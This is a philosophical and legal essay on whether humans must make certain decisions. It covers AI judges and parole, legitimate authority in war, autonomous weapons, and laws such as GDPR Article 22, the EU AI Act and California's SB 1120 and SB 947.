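Tasioulas sets out the case for AI judges before he answers it. Courts are slow, with a backlog of 30 million cases in India and 80 million in Brazil. They are also inconsistent: one American judge admitted 5 per cent of asylum seekers and another admitted 88 per cent. And a machine might one day write judgments that a panel of expert lawyers found as persuasive as a human judge's. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks that only habit would then keep people from accepting AI judges, because the result matters and not the process.

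Tasioulas replies that some processes have value apart from their results. Punishing an offender treats him as responsible for what he did, which is a kind of respect people do not show small children or animals. He asks whether the fullest form of this respect also requires a sentencer who can take responsibility for the sentence. A program cannot commit itself to upholding the law. Its designers are responsible for building it, but he thinks their responsibility is too distant and too widely shared to replace that of a judge who decides the case. He calls this consideration answerability.

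Answerability requires an identifiable person who made the decision and can answer for it, but any properly appointed judge would meet this requirement. A machine that was a moral agent could presumably answer for its decisions too, so an argument from answerability would not exclude it.

The argument also fits some decisions better than others. If punishment condemns a crime, as Dorfman and Harel think, it makes sense to want it imposed by someone capable of condemning. A parole board does not condemn Marsh again when it estimates the risk of releasing him. He may therefore have a stronger claim to a human decision at sentencing than at parole. Tasioulas expects the right to be strongest where a decision has serious effects and requires balancing values on which reasonable people differ, and he doubts that it covers traffic lights. He leaves open how much answerability should weigh in any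 given case.

### Judges who could themselves be judged

Jurors who convict a neighbour of dangerous driving know that they might one day be on trial themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility, and argue that it lets citizens see a judgment as something they do to themselves. On their view, the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it also has robot defendants. They do not claim that role-reversibility is why jury trials began, but they think it is among the best reasons to keep them.

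Any human who lives under the same law can meet this argument's requirement, so the argument does not explain the original parole case, where the clerk could end up in prison as easily as the board's members could. The requirement is harder for machines to meet than answerability is. A machine that was a moral agent would still fail if no court could ever try or punish it, because it would not be exposed to the kind of judgment it passed on others.

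Some human deciders also cannot face the kind of decision they make. A citizen who sits on an immigration tribunal cannot be deported, and a youth court judge can no longer be sentenced as a child. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that such people are still subject to other kinds of legal judgment. That seems reasonable, but it weakens the idea that the decider could have been in the place of the person being judged.

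In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One end might be restraint. People who know that a rule could be applied to them have a reason not to make it harsh, but a program has no interests of its own to protect and so may not need this check. Another might be self-rule. The citizens who voted for the parole statute can go to prison under it, so one could say that they still govern themselves, though only when they make the rule and not when someone applies it.

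*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023) takes the argument further. It argues that being able to imagine oneself in the defendant's place makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. Tasioulas is more cautious. He thinks there are good reasons for mercy, such as repentance or an abusive childhood, so engineers could build a program that gave lenient sentences in suitable cases. But he thinks the same sentence would mean something different coming from a machine, because a machine could not express the sympathy of someone who shares the human condition. He treats this sympathy as part of a wider value of solidarity, which exists when judge and citizen both use their reason to understand and apply the same law. A rational machine might share in some of that solidarity, but not in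 the sympathy.

Huq answers that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. He is correct that Marsh has no right to be treated mercifully. But Marsh could still have a right to ask someone who is capable of mercy, just as a prisoner may be entitled to apply for a pardon without being entitled to get one. This right would apply only where the law lets the decider be merciful. If the parole statute allows only a judgment about risk, a human board could not show Marsh mercy either.

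### Huq's objections and the right to a better decision

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, defects in how machines decide, and effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. He thinks people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality.

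Huq's most relevant arguments concern the person affected, who may have an interest in taking part in the decision whether or not it changes the result. Huq doubts that American law protects such an interest. The constitutional right to a lawyer, for example, mostly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for him. Defendants may represent themselves, but only within formal rules that many of them cannot follow. Huq admits that he has no complete reply to the view that citizens owe the law allegiance only if they can take part in its proceedings, because he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate.

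A human decider may also show more respect for a person's dignity, but Huq thinks the opposite may be true. A machine would spare a woman applying for welfare from having to watch a powerful stranger go through her failings and rank her in a few minutes, perhaps disliking her for no good reason. Huq also suspects that people want a human decider because of present habits, and that the next generation may find automated decisions ordinary. For now, he writes, the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference".

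This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human deciders are kind. It is less effective against Susienka, who cites Huq as an advocate of the right that he rejects. She claims that a person needs recognition from someone able to give it. The machine may spare the woman at the welfare office contempt but also deny her recognition. Because people will weigh these differently, Huq's example is a reason to prefer an opt-out or an appeal over an outright ban. Susienka seems open to this, since she would not stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, perhaps because human judges had a history of bias against people like them.

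In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese draws a more general lesson from Huq. He argues that if machines do better than people in the respects that matter, that is at least an initial case against any right to a human decision. He thinks people may eventually claim a right to machine decisions in some areas.

In the parole case, the program and the board decide equally well. Under Coglianese's principle, either would therefore be allowed to decide, but only if it doesn't matter whether the decider can answer for the decision or bear its weight, and the two sides disagree about that. Someone who thinks answerability makes a decision better could accept the principle and still demand a human judge.

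Cox objects that arguments for a "better" decision assume either that people know what better is or that they can simply pick a goal and build it into the machine. She argues that picking a goal in advance is a mistake because it ignores how much may be at stake if the choice is wrong. If designers programmed a system with the reading of the parole statute they thought 60 per cent likely to be right, it would apply that reading to every prisoner, however terrible the consequences if the reading was wrong.

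Her objection also shows where the assumption of equal accuracy fails. Someone can check a prediction that Marsh will reoffend by waiting to see what he does, but that kind of check can't show whether a 10 per cent risk is low enough to justify releasing him. For questions of the second kind, Cox thinks people should ask whether to set one rule for thousands of cases or decide each case separately. She does not claim to have a general answer. Self-driving cars probably need rules made in advance, because there is no time to deliberate in a crash, but courts may exist partly to confront hard cases as they come up.

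Even where it is better to decide one case at a time, it does not follow that a human must decide. Cox reports that engineers are already trying to build systems that can register uncertainty about their own goals. If they succeed, a machine could leave hard questions open until a case raised them. Cox's argument would then count against fixing a machine's goals too early, but it would leave the question of who decides as Susienka and Tasioulas framed it.

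### What people prefer

People differ in whether they say they prefer human decision-makers. Susienka cites a 2021 poll by IE University in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know the human may make more mistakes, though she would choose the algorithm herself.

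These findings measure different things. People who say they would replace legislators with AI may just be frustrated with the legislators, and Susienka thinks mistrust may explain part of the poll's result. The poll did not hold the quality of decisions fixed, so its results could reflect views about who should decide or about who would decide well. Dhami's evidence better separates these views, because the offenders she describes would accept more errors to have a human decide. But she is describing people she has met and does not count how many agreed, and the offenders may have been hoping for leniency.

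Preferences can also change with experience. Coglianese points out that eBay settles many disputes between buyers and sellers with a fully automated tool, and that customers who have used it are more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. That shows they were satisfied with the service, but it is little evidence of how people would feel about automated prison sentencing, since a defendant cannot go elsewhere.

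Even a clear and stable preference for human deciders would not establish a duty to use them. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer. The residents had a legitimate say in how their city was run, but it is hard to believe that a program wrongs anyone by picking the right street to dig up. And if majority preference created a duty to use human deciders, the 2021 poll would imply that Europeans had a duty to give machines some seats in parliament.

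A person's preference about who decides matters more when the decision is theirs to make. Ms B could have asked a program to choose her treatment, or refused to involve one, because the choice was hers. Marsh cannot choose who rules on his parole, just as he could not insist on the most lenient member of the board. A legislature might still let prisoners opt out of the program because most of them want to. Using the program to rule on Marsh after he had opted out would then breach a duty about who decides, but that duty would come from the statute, not from anyone's preference.

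## Who may decide to go to war and who may decide to kill

War raises the questions of who may decide that a country will fight and who may then decide which people to kill. Writers on the first question have mostly argued about which human beings may make the decision. The second used to concern only soldiers and their commanders, but now that weapons can find targets by themselves, it also includes whether a human being must decide at all.

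### Why Aquinas reserved war to rulers

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas sets three conditions for a just war in *War*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*. A ruler must order the war, the people attacked must deserve it for some fault, and those who fight must intend to promote good and avoid evil. Philosophers now call the first condition legitimate authority and the second just cause. Because Aquinas lists the two separately, a private person with an excellent reason to fight still may not start a war.

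Aquinas says a private person does not need a war to settle a grievance, because he can take it to a superior's court. He also says a private person has no right to call up the many people a war requires. Rulers are responsible for the community's safety, and Aquinas thinks this lets them fight enemies abroad just as it lets them punish criminals at home. His point about courts fails for a minority whose own ruler is killing them, since they have no higher court to go to.

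He also limits who may fight. Bishops and priests may urge others to fight a just war, but may not fight themselves. He says this is because killing does not suit their office, not because fighting is a sin. A bishop who fought bravely and lawfully for a just cause would still break the rule.

### Fabre's case for private war

The political philosopher Cécile Fabre rejects the condition of legitimate authority. In *Cosmopolitan War* she claims "that individuals can wage war in a private capacity", as Uwe Steinhoff reports in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Steinhoff adds that he had already reached the same conclusion without relying on cosmopolitanism.

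Parry (2017) explains the reasoning in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, where he places Fabre among those he calls reductivists, who hold that the same moral principles apply to killing in war as to killing anywhere else. Reductivists usually recognise two justifications for killing. Someone may be liable to be killed, meaning that she has lost her right not to be killed, for example by helping to threaten others unjustly. Or killing her may be the lesser evil, because it prevents much greater harm. Neither justification depends on who does the killing, so a passer-by may shoot a murderer to save his victim without an official's permission. If a just war is many such acts added together, a parliament's vote cannot be necessary for it. Reductivists accept that organisation matters, but only because it helps a group meet other conditions, such as having a reasonable chance of success.

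### Whom an unauthorised war wrongs

Suppose a foreign army seizes a province of a small republic and starts driving out the residents. Under the republic's constitution, an elected assembly decides whether to go to war. In one case, the assembly votes to retake the province. In the other, General Brandt orders the attack without consulting anyone. The same soldiers fight the same battles for the same cause, and the same people die, so if Brandt's war wrongs anybody, the fault does not lie in its cause or its conduct.

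The invading soldiers have the weakest complaint. If they lost their right not to be killed because they drove people from their homes, Brandt does not deprive them of any right by deciding in place of the assembly. They also had no part in choosing the assembly, so its vote would not have given them any say.

The people of the province may have a better complaint, because Brandt claims to fight for them. In Parry's example, Angela unjustly attacks Vicky, and Vicky, who is competent to decide, refuses Rachel's help. Parry thinks it would be wrong for Rachel to defend her anyway. He suggests that war similarly requires the consent of the people it defends, and that reductivists could accept this because the requirement already applies between individuals.

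It is hard to say whose consent counts. Parry imagines that the Welsh start to oppress the Scots violently and that France considers a rescue. If every British citizen has a vote, the English could block a rescue that all the Scots want. If only the Scots have a vote, other people who may face refugees or stray bombs have no say. A majority also cannot always decide for everyone. Suppose kidnappers are torturing ten members of a religious group. Eight refuse rescue because they reject violence, and two want it. Parry thinks a rescuer may shoot the kidnappers, since the eight cannot refuse on behalf of the two. He thinks a majority may have more say in a war, because wars often defend things people share, such as territory and self-government, and because they endanger the people they are meant to save.

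But consent does not fully explain what Brandt did wrong. If nearly everyone in the province wants the army to come, he has their consent as much as the assembly would have.

Brandt's conscripts and taxpayers have a complaint specifically about him. *Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* calls a war public if it defends a public right, such as a people's right to govern itself, or uses public means, such as conscription and taxation. Someone who wages a public war without authority dominates the people he claims to act for. Brandt makes conscripts risk their lives, and makes taxpayers pay, for a decision that the assembly, not he, had the right to make on their behalf.

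Suppose instead that Brandt resigns, buys rifles with his savings, and leads volunteers who want only to protect their own lives and houses. *Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* treats this as a private war, which needs no authority. So Fabre seems right about some wars. Aquinas's remark about calling up a multitude also makes more sense here, because the general needs authority once he relies on people who have not volunteered.

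Lazar traces the authority for a public war to authorisation by the people, while the paper follows Kant and traces it to a legitimate state that administers justice for them. In a note, the paper accepts that, for Kantians, South Africans could not rightfully fight apartheid, because they lacked a legitimate state. This is hard to believe, but the paper makes it easier to accept by treating the requirement of legitimate authority as pro tanto, so that in extreme conditions, strong enough reasons can justify a public war without it.

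Authority might also affect what soldiers may do once a war has started. Parry uses Raz's theory to argue that soldiers must sometimes obey mistaken orders to kill. If their commanders judge targets more reliably than they do, soldiers who generally obey will do better than soldiers who second-guess every order. Suppose an officer reasonably but wrongly believes that a warehouse holds ammunition and orders Private Lund to shell it. Lund may have a duty to fire, although the people inside are not liable to be killed and killing them prevents no greater harm. He would have no such duty if the mistake were clear. This argument rests on reliability and coordination, so it seems to apply equally to a machine that identifies targets better than the officer does. Anyone who thinks only the officer may give the order needs a further reason.

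### A human decision in every attack

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), by the philosopher Peter Asaro, gives a more precise definition based on the six steps that the US Air Force uses to describe an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A weapon is autonomous if it carries out the targeting or engaging step without direct human control. A drone that flies itself but waits for a person to fire is not autonomous by this definition.

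Asaro argues from the rights to life and due process. People may override someone's right to life only under limited conditions, and a killing is arbitrary if nobody judges whether those conditions hold. He thinks only a human being can make this judgment, because the laws of war need interpretation. For example, under the Red Cross's guidelines, a civilian loses protection by taking part in the fighting only if his act is likely to do enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. A soldier who sees a farmer digging beside a road at night has to work out what the farmer is doing and why.

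Asaro says due process is essentially the right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to human understanding. He adds that an officer may pass the authority to kill only to another responsible human being, and must then oversee that person. He concludes that people have a duty not to let a machine start an attack, however well it performs, unless a person has judged the attack legitimate "in each and every case".

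The due process argument is less convincing in war than in court. A sniper's target cannot question the rules or appeal to anyone, even though a human decides to shoot him. If a machine replaced the sniper, the target would lose only the chance that the sniper would have second thoughts. Asaro's argument therefore depends heavily on the more general claim that a machine cannot take responsibility for a decision.

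Asaro asks for an informed human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force. This is also a weaker demand than the slogan that a person must choose everyone who dies. When an artillery crew shells a trench, its commander can make such a decision even though the crew does not consider each soldier inside.

### War as the use of state power

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), Lieblich and Benvenisti are dissatisfied with a debate in which one side judges autonomous weapons by their results and the other rejects them regardless. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion* (2016), Lieblich presented their argument to government experts in Geneva as a middle way. He says that critics such as Asaro do not explain why due process applies in war, where armies traditionally treated everyone on the other side as part of the enemy.

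Lieblich's explanation starts from the wars that advanced armies now usually fight, against armed groups in failing states. The civilians there often have no accountable government to protect them, and the attacking state decides their fate. He argues that the attacker is then using executive power over individuals, much as a government office does, so it should follow basic principles of administrative law. One is that an official with discretion must consider each case and may not bind herself in advance. This respects the person affected and, over time, produces better decisions, because nobody can foresee every situation. Lieblich finds a similar idea in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians. He takes this to require judgment up to the last moment before an attack.

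He argues that using an autonomous weapon breaks this duty because its programming determines in advance how it will treat people whom nobody has yet considered. He also points to a 1995 European directive that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. He doubts that states may let machines make such decisions about foreigners if they limit them for their own citizens.

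Lieblich's conclusion holds only while machines lack "true discretion", which he links to the ability to reflect on their own thinking. If a machine gained that ability, Asaro's argument would still exclude it, but Lieblich's would not. Lieblich's description also fits a weapon that follows a fixed list of rules better than one that has learned from examples and can respond to situations its designers never listed. But a weapon could respond to such situations without being able to reconsider whether to attack, so his objection may still apply to it.

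A weapon on the open sea, where only enemy warships are present, is a harder case for Lieblich. He replies that if soldiers may be killed because they are a threat, someone still has to notice when they stop being one, for example when a crew has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

### A weapon that makes fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work Asaro criticises, proposed programming the laws of war into weapons, with an "ethical governor" to block unlawful attacks. A robot can also hold fire and risk being destroyed when a frightened soldier would shoot. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks soldiers would unlawfully kill ten civilians and the weapon would kill four. Keeping the decision with soldiers would then result in six more unlawful civilian deaths.

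Asaro replies that the weapon's software could advise soldiers instead of replacing them, and that operating weapons remotely already spares them much of the fear that causes mistakes. If soldiers with this advice killed only four civilians, nobody would have to choose between human judgment and civilian lives. But if they often ignored good advice and killed eight, following Asaro's principle would mean four more civilian deaths. Lieblich thinks such cases are awkward for anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on principle, since they have to prefer more deaths to fewer only because a machine is involved.

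Counting only unlawful deaths also leaves out lawful killings that a soldier might have chosen not to carry out. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) argues that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to, and that people can show more restraint than the law demands. A soldier might spare an enemy conscript who is bathing in a river. If the weapon kills him, its count of four unlawful deaths stays the same. This is a good reason to count all deaths, but a weapon might still cause fewer of them if frightened soldiers kill more people than merciful ones spare.

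*Crimes of Dispassion* objects that the case for these weapons idealises them, and argues that they also erode the moral restraint of the people who use them. Both are objections to the assumed figures. Someone who thinks a human being should make the decision has to hold that view even if the figures are right.

### Whether the commander has already decided

Defenders of autonomous weapons can deny that the machine decides, because its programmers and the commander who launches it have already used their judgment. Lieblich replies that if the commander can foresee exactly what the weapon will do, it is too simple to follow the laws of war, and if she cannot, she has not exercised the judgment that the law requires. He adds that if she can adjust the weapon significantly until the last minute, it may not be autonomous. Programming it to stop when a situation becomes complex does not help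 either, because recognising complexity itself takes judgment.

The dilemma seems too strict. Suppose a captain knows that the only ships in a bay are three enemy warships, and launches a missile that will hit whichever it detects first. She does not know which ship it will hit, but the missile can be simple because she has already considered all three and made the difficult judgment that attacking any of them is justified.

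Suppose she instead sends a weapon over a town for six hours with instructions to attack enemy fighters. The weapon must determine whether a man on a roof is a fighter or is repairing an aerial. She decided to use force in the town, but she did not decide that this man was a lawful target. She is like a parole board that tells a program to release safe prisoners, rather than one that writes a complete rule. A smaller area, a shorter time and a more exact description of the target all make it more plausible that the commander decided whom to attack.

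Putting a person in front of a screen is also not enough. Asaro says someone who has to approve a stream of targets without time, training or information may be no better than an automaton.

### What states have agreed

As of December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have negotiated about them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members act by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts three years to work on the elements of a possible agreement. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair said the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

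The convention's review conference in November then gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and opponents included Russia, the United States and Israel.

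Existing law still applies to these weapons. The First Additional Protocol addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This wording assumes that people decide, as Asaro and Lieblich emphasise, but it does not expressly require a person to choose each target.

The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, quoted by Lieblich and Benvenisti, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to make each decision, because an official could decide that human judgment at launch is enough. Senior officials could also approve exceptions to the directive.

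Proposals for new law differ on which decisions people must make. Asaro's would require a human decision in each use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under its proposal, only people could choose a human target, but a machine might still select an incoming missile to attack. During consultations in early 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that do not allow "meaningful human control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

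"Control" could mean deciding or supervising. Military writers say that a person is "in the loop" if an attack needs her decision, and "on the loop" if she supervises weapons that carry out many of the steps themselves. A supervisor who can stop any of ten weapons has some control over all of them, but she has not decided on an attack that she did not notice in time to stop it. A treaty that required only human control could therefore permit that attack, unless it defined control as making the decision.

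## Which institutional and automated decisions carry the duty

Banks, employers and councils make millions of decisions every day, often by computer. Few are as grave as an attack or a prison sentence, and it would be absurd to require a particular agent for each. The arguments so far suggest five conditions for identifying the decisions that need the right decider. Some of these conditions are reasons to require a decider with permission, some are reasons to require a human being, and one is a reason to require a particular person.

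### Five conditions

The duty applies only when the decider has power over someone else. A practical check is what that person can do if the decision goes against him. A renter rejected by one landlord can try another, but if every landlord in town buys the same tenant score, the company that produces it has a power over him that no single landlord had. Ms B exercised no power over anyone else by refusing her ventilator, but her doctors exercised a great deal over her by leaving it on.

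For a decision to carry the duty, the stakes must be high, which depends on how much the person may lose and whether anyone can put it right later. For example, a council can refund a fine it should not have issued, but nobody can restore two years that a child spent away from her parents.

A decision carries the duty only if it sets or enforces rules that people live under. A housing office that allocates flats governs the people on its waiting list, and they can object if it had no right to do so. An aunt who chooses which nephew will inherit her house has power over her nephews, and the stakes may be high, but she does not govern them and needs nobody's authorisation.

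The decision must also need judgment, meaning that two competent people who knew the facts and the rule could still disagree in good faith. A decision is mechanical if they could differ only because one of them made a mistake. The duty still partly applies to mechanical decisions because it matters who wrote the rule, as it did with the parole board's published rule.

Finally, a role or relationship may already tie a particular agent to the person affected. For example, a judge who has listened to the witnesses for three weeks should give the verdict, rather than an equally able colleague who has only read the transcript.

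It hardly matters who makes a decision unless the decider has power over others. If the decision also sets or enforces rules, the decider needs a right to govern the people subject to them. High stakes and the need for judgment strengthen the case for a human decider, because Susienka and Tasioulas are concerned with grave decisions that someone should weigh and answer for. A role singles out one person or office to decide. Most of these conditions come in degrees, so they usually give a stronger or weaker reason rather than a plain yes or no.

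### Platforms, employers and insurers

Lazar thinks the question of who decides arises wherever power governs people and the stakes are high, whether or not a state holds the power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) applies his standards of justified ends, legitimate procedure and proper authority to what he calls algorithmic intermediaries, the computer systems through which people now communicate, trade and work. His examples include social networks, search engines, app stores, Uber and the software that monitors Amazon's warehouse workers. These systems shape the relations between the people they connect and adjust as those people respond, whereas a passive conduit only carries messages. Lazar thinks people can use this power properly if they meet his standards, so he does not want to abolish it.

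A platform can meet the requirement of legitimate procedure by publishing its rules and hearing appeals, but the authority to decide is harder to obtain. Users' acceptance of the terms of service may be enough to give a knitting forum that authority, because members can easily leave. Acceptance counts for much less on a network where most of a country argues about politics, because anyone who leaves loses the audience. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point out that users get a contract but no membership, mandate or representation. They conclude that platforms have a structural lack of legitimacy, which no technology or voluntary promise can fix.

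That seems right about a company that in effect decides what a nation reads. But that does not mean the government should make those decisions itself, since ministers have a stake in which criticisms of them people see. A legislature could instead define what platforms must remove and leave disputed cases to an independent body.

An employer's right to dismiss people comes from contracts and labour law, so it does not need a vote of the citizens, but it belongs to the employer. Suppose a warehouse uses purchased software to score its workers from 0 to 100 and dismisses everyone who scores below 40. If the managers chose 40 knowing what the score measures, the decision is theirs, however harsh. If the supplier chose it and the managers never asked why, the supplier has largely decided who loses their job, even though the workers never agreed to work for it.

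Health insurers have a conflict of interest as well. An insurer that has promised to pay for medically necessary treatment also decides which treatments are necessary, and it saves money whenever it decides that one isn't. A doctor employed by the insurer shares some of that interest, but she also has professional duties that conflict with it.

### A core that governments cannot delegate

Engin and colleagues propose a "non-delegable core" of government decisions that algorithms may not make, however capable they become. A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. The proposal requires a human to be present in the act of deciding, so remote supervision or later review is not enough.

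The argument rests on accountability, roughly what Tasioulas calls answerability. It does not assume that people judge better than machines, which the paper treats as unresolved. Engineers can log a program's outputs and inspect its reasoning, but the program cannot bear responsibility for using public power. Adding a second program to check the first does not help, because the chain of authorisation still does not reach a person. A more capable program would not help either, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that performs well and so defer to it more.

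The paper's main illustration is Robodebt, in which the Australian government progressively removed human review of its debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. This is good evidence that removing people from a process can make responsibility disappear. It is weaker evidence about capable programs, because Robodebt made crude mistakes that a better program would have avoided.

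A critic could say that automated decisions are still human ones because people write the rules that programs follow. Engin and colleagues reply that core decisions are those for which rules written in advance are inadequate. This reply fits only one of their four criteria. Suppose a statute requires the deportation of every foreigner sentenced to more than five years in prison. Deportation is coercive and hard to reverse, but a program could apply the rule correctly from court records. If a person must still decide each case, it must be for another reason, perhaps Susienka's view that somebody must bear the moral weight of the order.

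The proposal also concerns which human should decide. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, while the UK Parliament controls data protection and the regulation of medical devices. Engin and colleagues argue that authority for a system used in those services must come from the level of government responsible for health. By their argument, even a conscientious official from a UK ministry would be the wrong person to make these decisions.

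Some harms appear only across many decisions. Deleting one post rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of deletions can narrow public discussion. For such harms, the paper requires continuous monitoring by an institution that can correct them. This duty to assign a monitor is much less demanding than a duty to have a person decide on every post.

### What governments have endorsed and enacted

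*The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, found that political bodies with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a right to a human decision. These include the United Arab Emirates and Uruguay. The survey covers the same three forms of the right as Tasioulas, but only a ban on using machines determines from the start who may not decide. A right to appeal to a human still allows a machine to make the first decision.

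Endorsements in ethics guidelines commit governments to little. A white paper by the legal scholar Yuval Shany finds few, if any, effective international efforts to adapt human rights law to AI. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), a forum of data protection authorities, has a resolution on human oversight of automated decisions. Its sponsors come from countries including France and Korea, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding law. The laws below bind organisations or soon will.

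| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | In force; proposal to reword it | Rules out a computer alone for significant decisions, with exceptions | Yes, under two of the exceptions |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | These rules in force since February 2026 | Restricts a computer alone mainly where it uses sensitive data | Yes |
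| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enacted; high-risk duties postponed | Mostly silent; regulates how people oversee systems | No |
| California SB 1120 | In force since January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | Through separate procedures |
| California SB 947 | Signed; operative from 1 July 2027 | Rules out a computer alone; any human may corroborate | No appeal, but a notice and a human contact |

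Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It does not specify which person should decide instead. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and have someone at the organisation intervene, so the rule often permits an automated decision and gives the person a right to have it reviewed.

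In November 2025 the European Commission proposed wording that would move Article 22 further in that direction. The new text would permit solely automated decisions under the same three exceptions, and a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The change needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council.

Britain has already gone further, replacing its general restriction on automated decisions in a 2025 Act with permission subject to safeguards. Organisations may automate most decisions that have significant effects if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The rules do not cover decisions in which a person had "meaningful" involvement, and ministers can make regulations about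 what counts as meaningful.

The EU AI Act mainly regulates how decisions are made rather than who makes them. Developers must design high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and employment, so that people can understand, override and stop them. The organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These overseers must be able to override a decision, but they do not have to make it themselves. The Act comes closer to regulating who decides in its rule on systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features. In most such cases, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

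California's health insurance law, SB 1120, is the clearest example of a duty about who decides. As DLA Piper (2024) summarises it, only a licensed physician or healthcare professional may determine medical necessity, and no software may deny, delay or modify care on that ground. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduces the text, which also covers companies that review claims for insurers, so an insurer cannot avoid the rule by hiring a contractor. The software ban does not mention approvals, which makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from refusals. It is less clear whether an automatic approval would count as a determination of medical necessity.

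California law already tied the decision to a profession before the legislature extended the rule to cover software. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill describes existing law under which a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, could approve or refuse such requests. The legislature added similar rules in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that another new law stops lawyers from handing core work such as drafting briefs to AI.

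### The Californian law on dismissal

SB 947, by contrast, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

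The statute lets any human corroborate the system's output, using the same data the system used. This is less than PYMNTS describes, which is a requirement that a manager support the dismissal with other evidence. Someone who has never met the worker could therefore compare the score with the figures behind it, find that they match, and approve the dismissal. This check would catch some errors, but it would not ensure that anyone had judged whether the worker deserved to lose the job.

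The law's definitions reflect some of the five conditions. The law covers systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affect people, and it excludes calculators and databases. It therefore applies only when a decision requires judgment and the stakes are high enough. Article 22 also has a threshold for the stakes, but it makes no exception for mechanical decisions.

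Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. HR Dive reports that he objected to requiring notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill applied to nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and covered independent contractors. The new law covers only employees. During its passage, legislators also removed "deactivation", the usual term for cutting a worker off from an app, from the decisions that need corroboration. Excluding contractors is hard to justify by differences in power or stakes, because a courier who works as a contractor may depend on an app as much as a warehouse worker depends on an employer.

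Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the law and its Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and penalties. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the agreement includes its own protection from algorithmic management. So the legislature treated the requirement for a human decision as a protection that workers can bargain away, much as Article 22 lets people consent to automation, and not as a duty owed to workers whatever they prefer.

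### Four decisions about Marsh

Suppose Marsh has been released. He parks for two hours in a one-hour bay, a camera records it, and the council's program sends him a $60 fine. The council has power over him and is enforcing a public rule, so it must have the authority to issue fines. But no human being needs to make the decision, because the stakes are low, the rule is mechanical, and nobody has a special relationship with him that bears on his parking.

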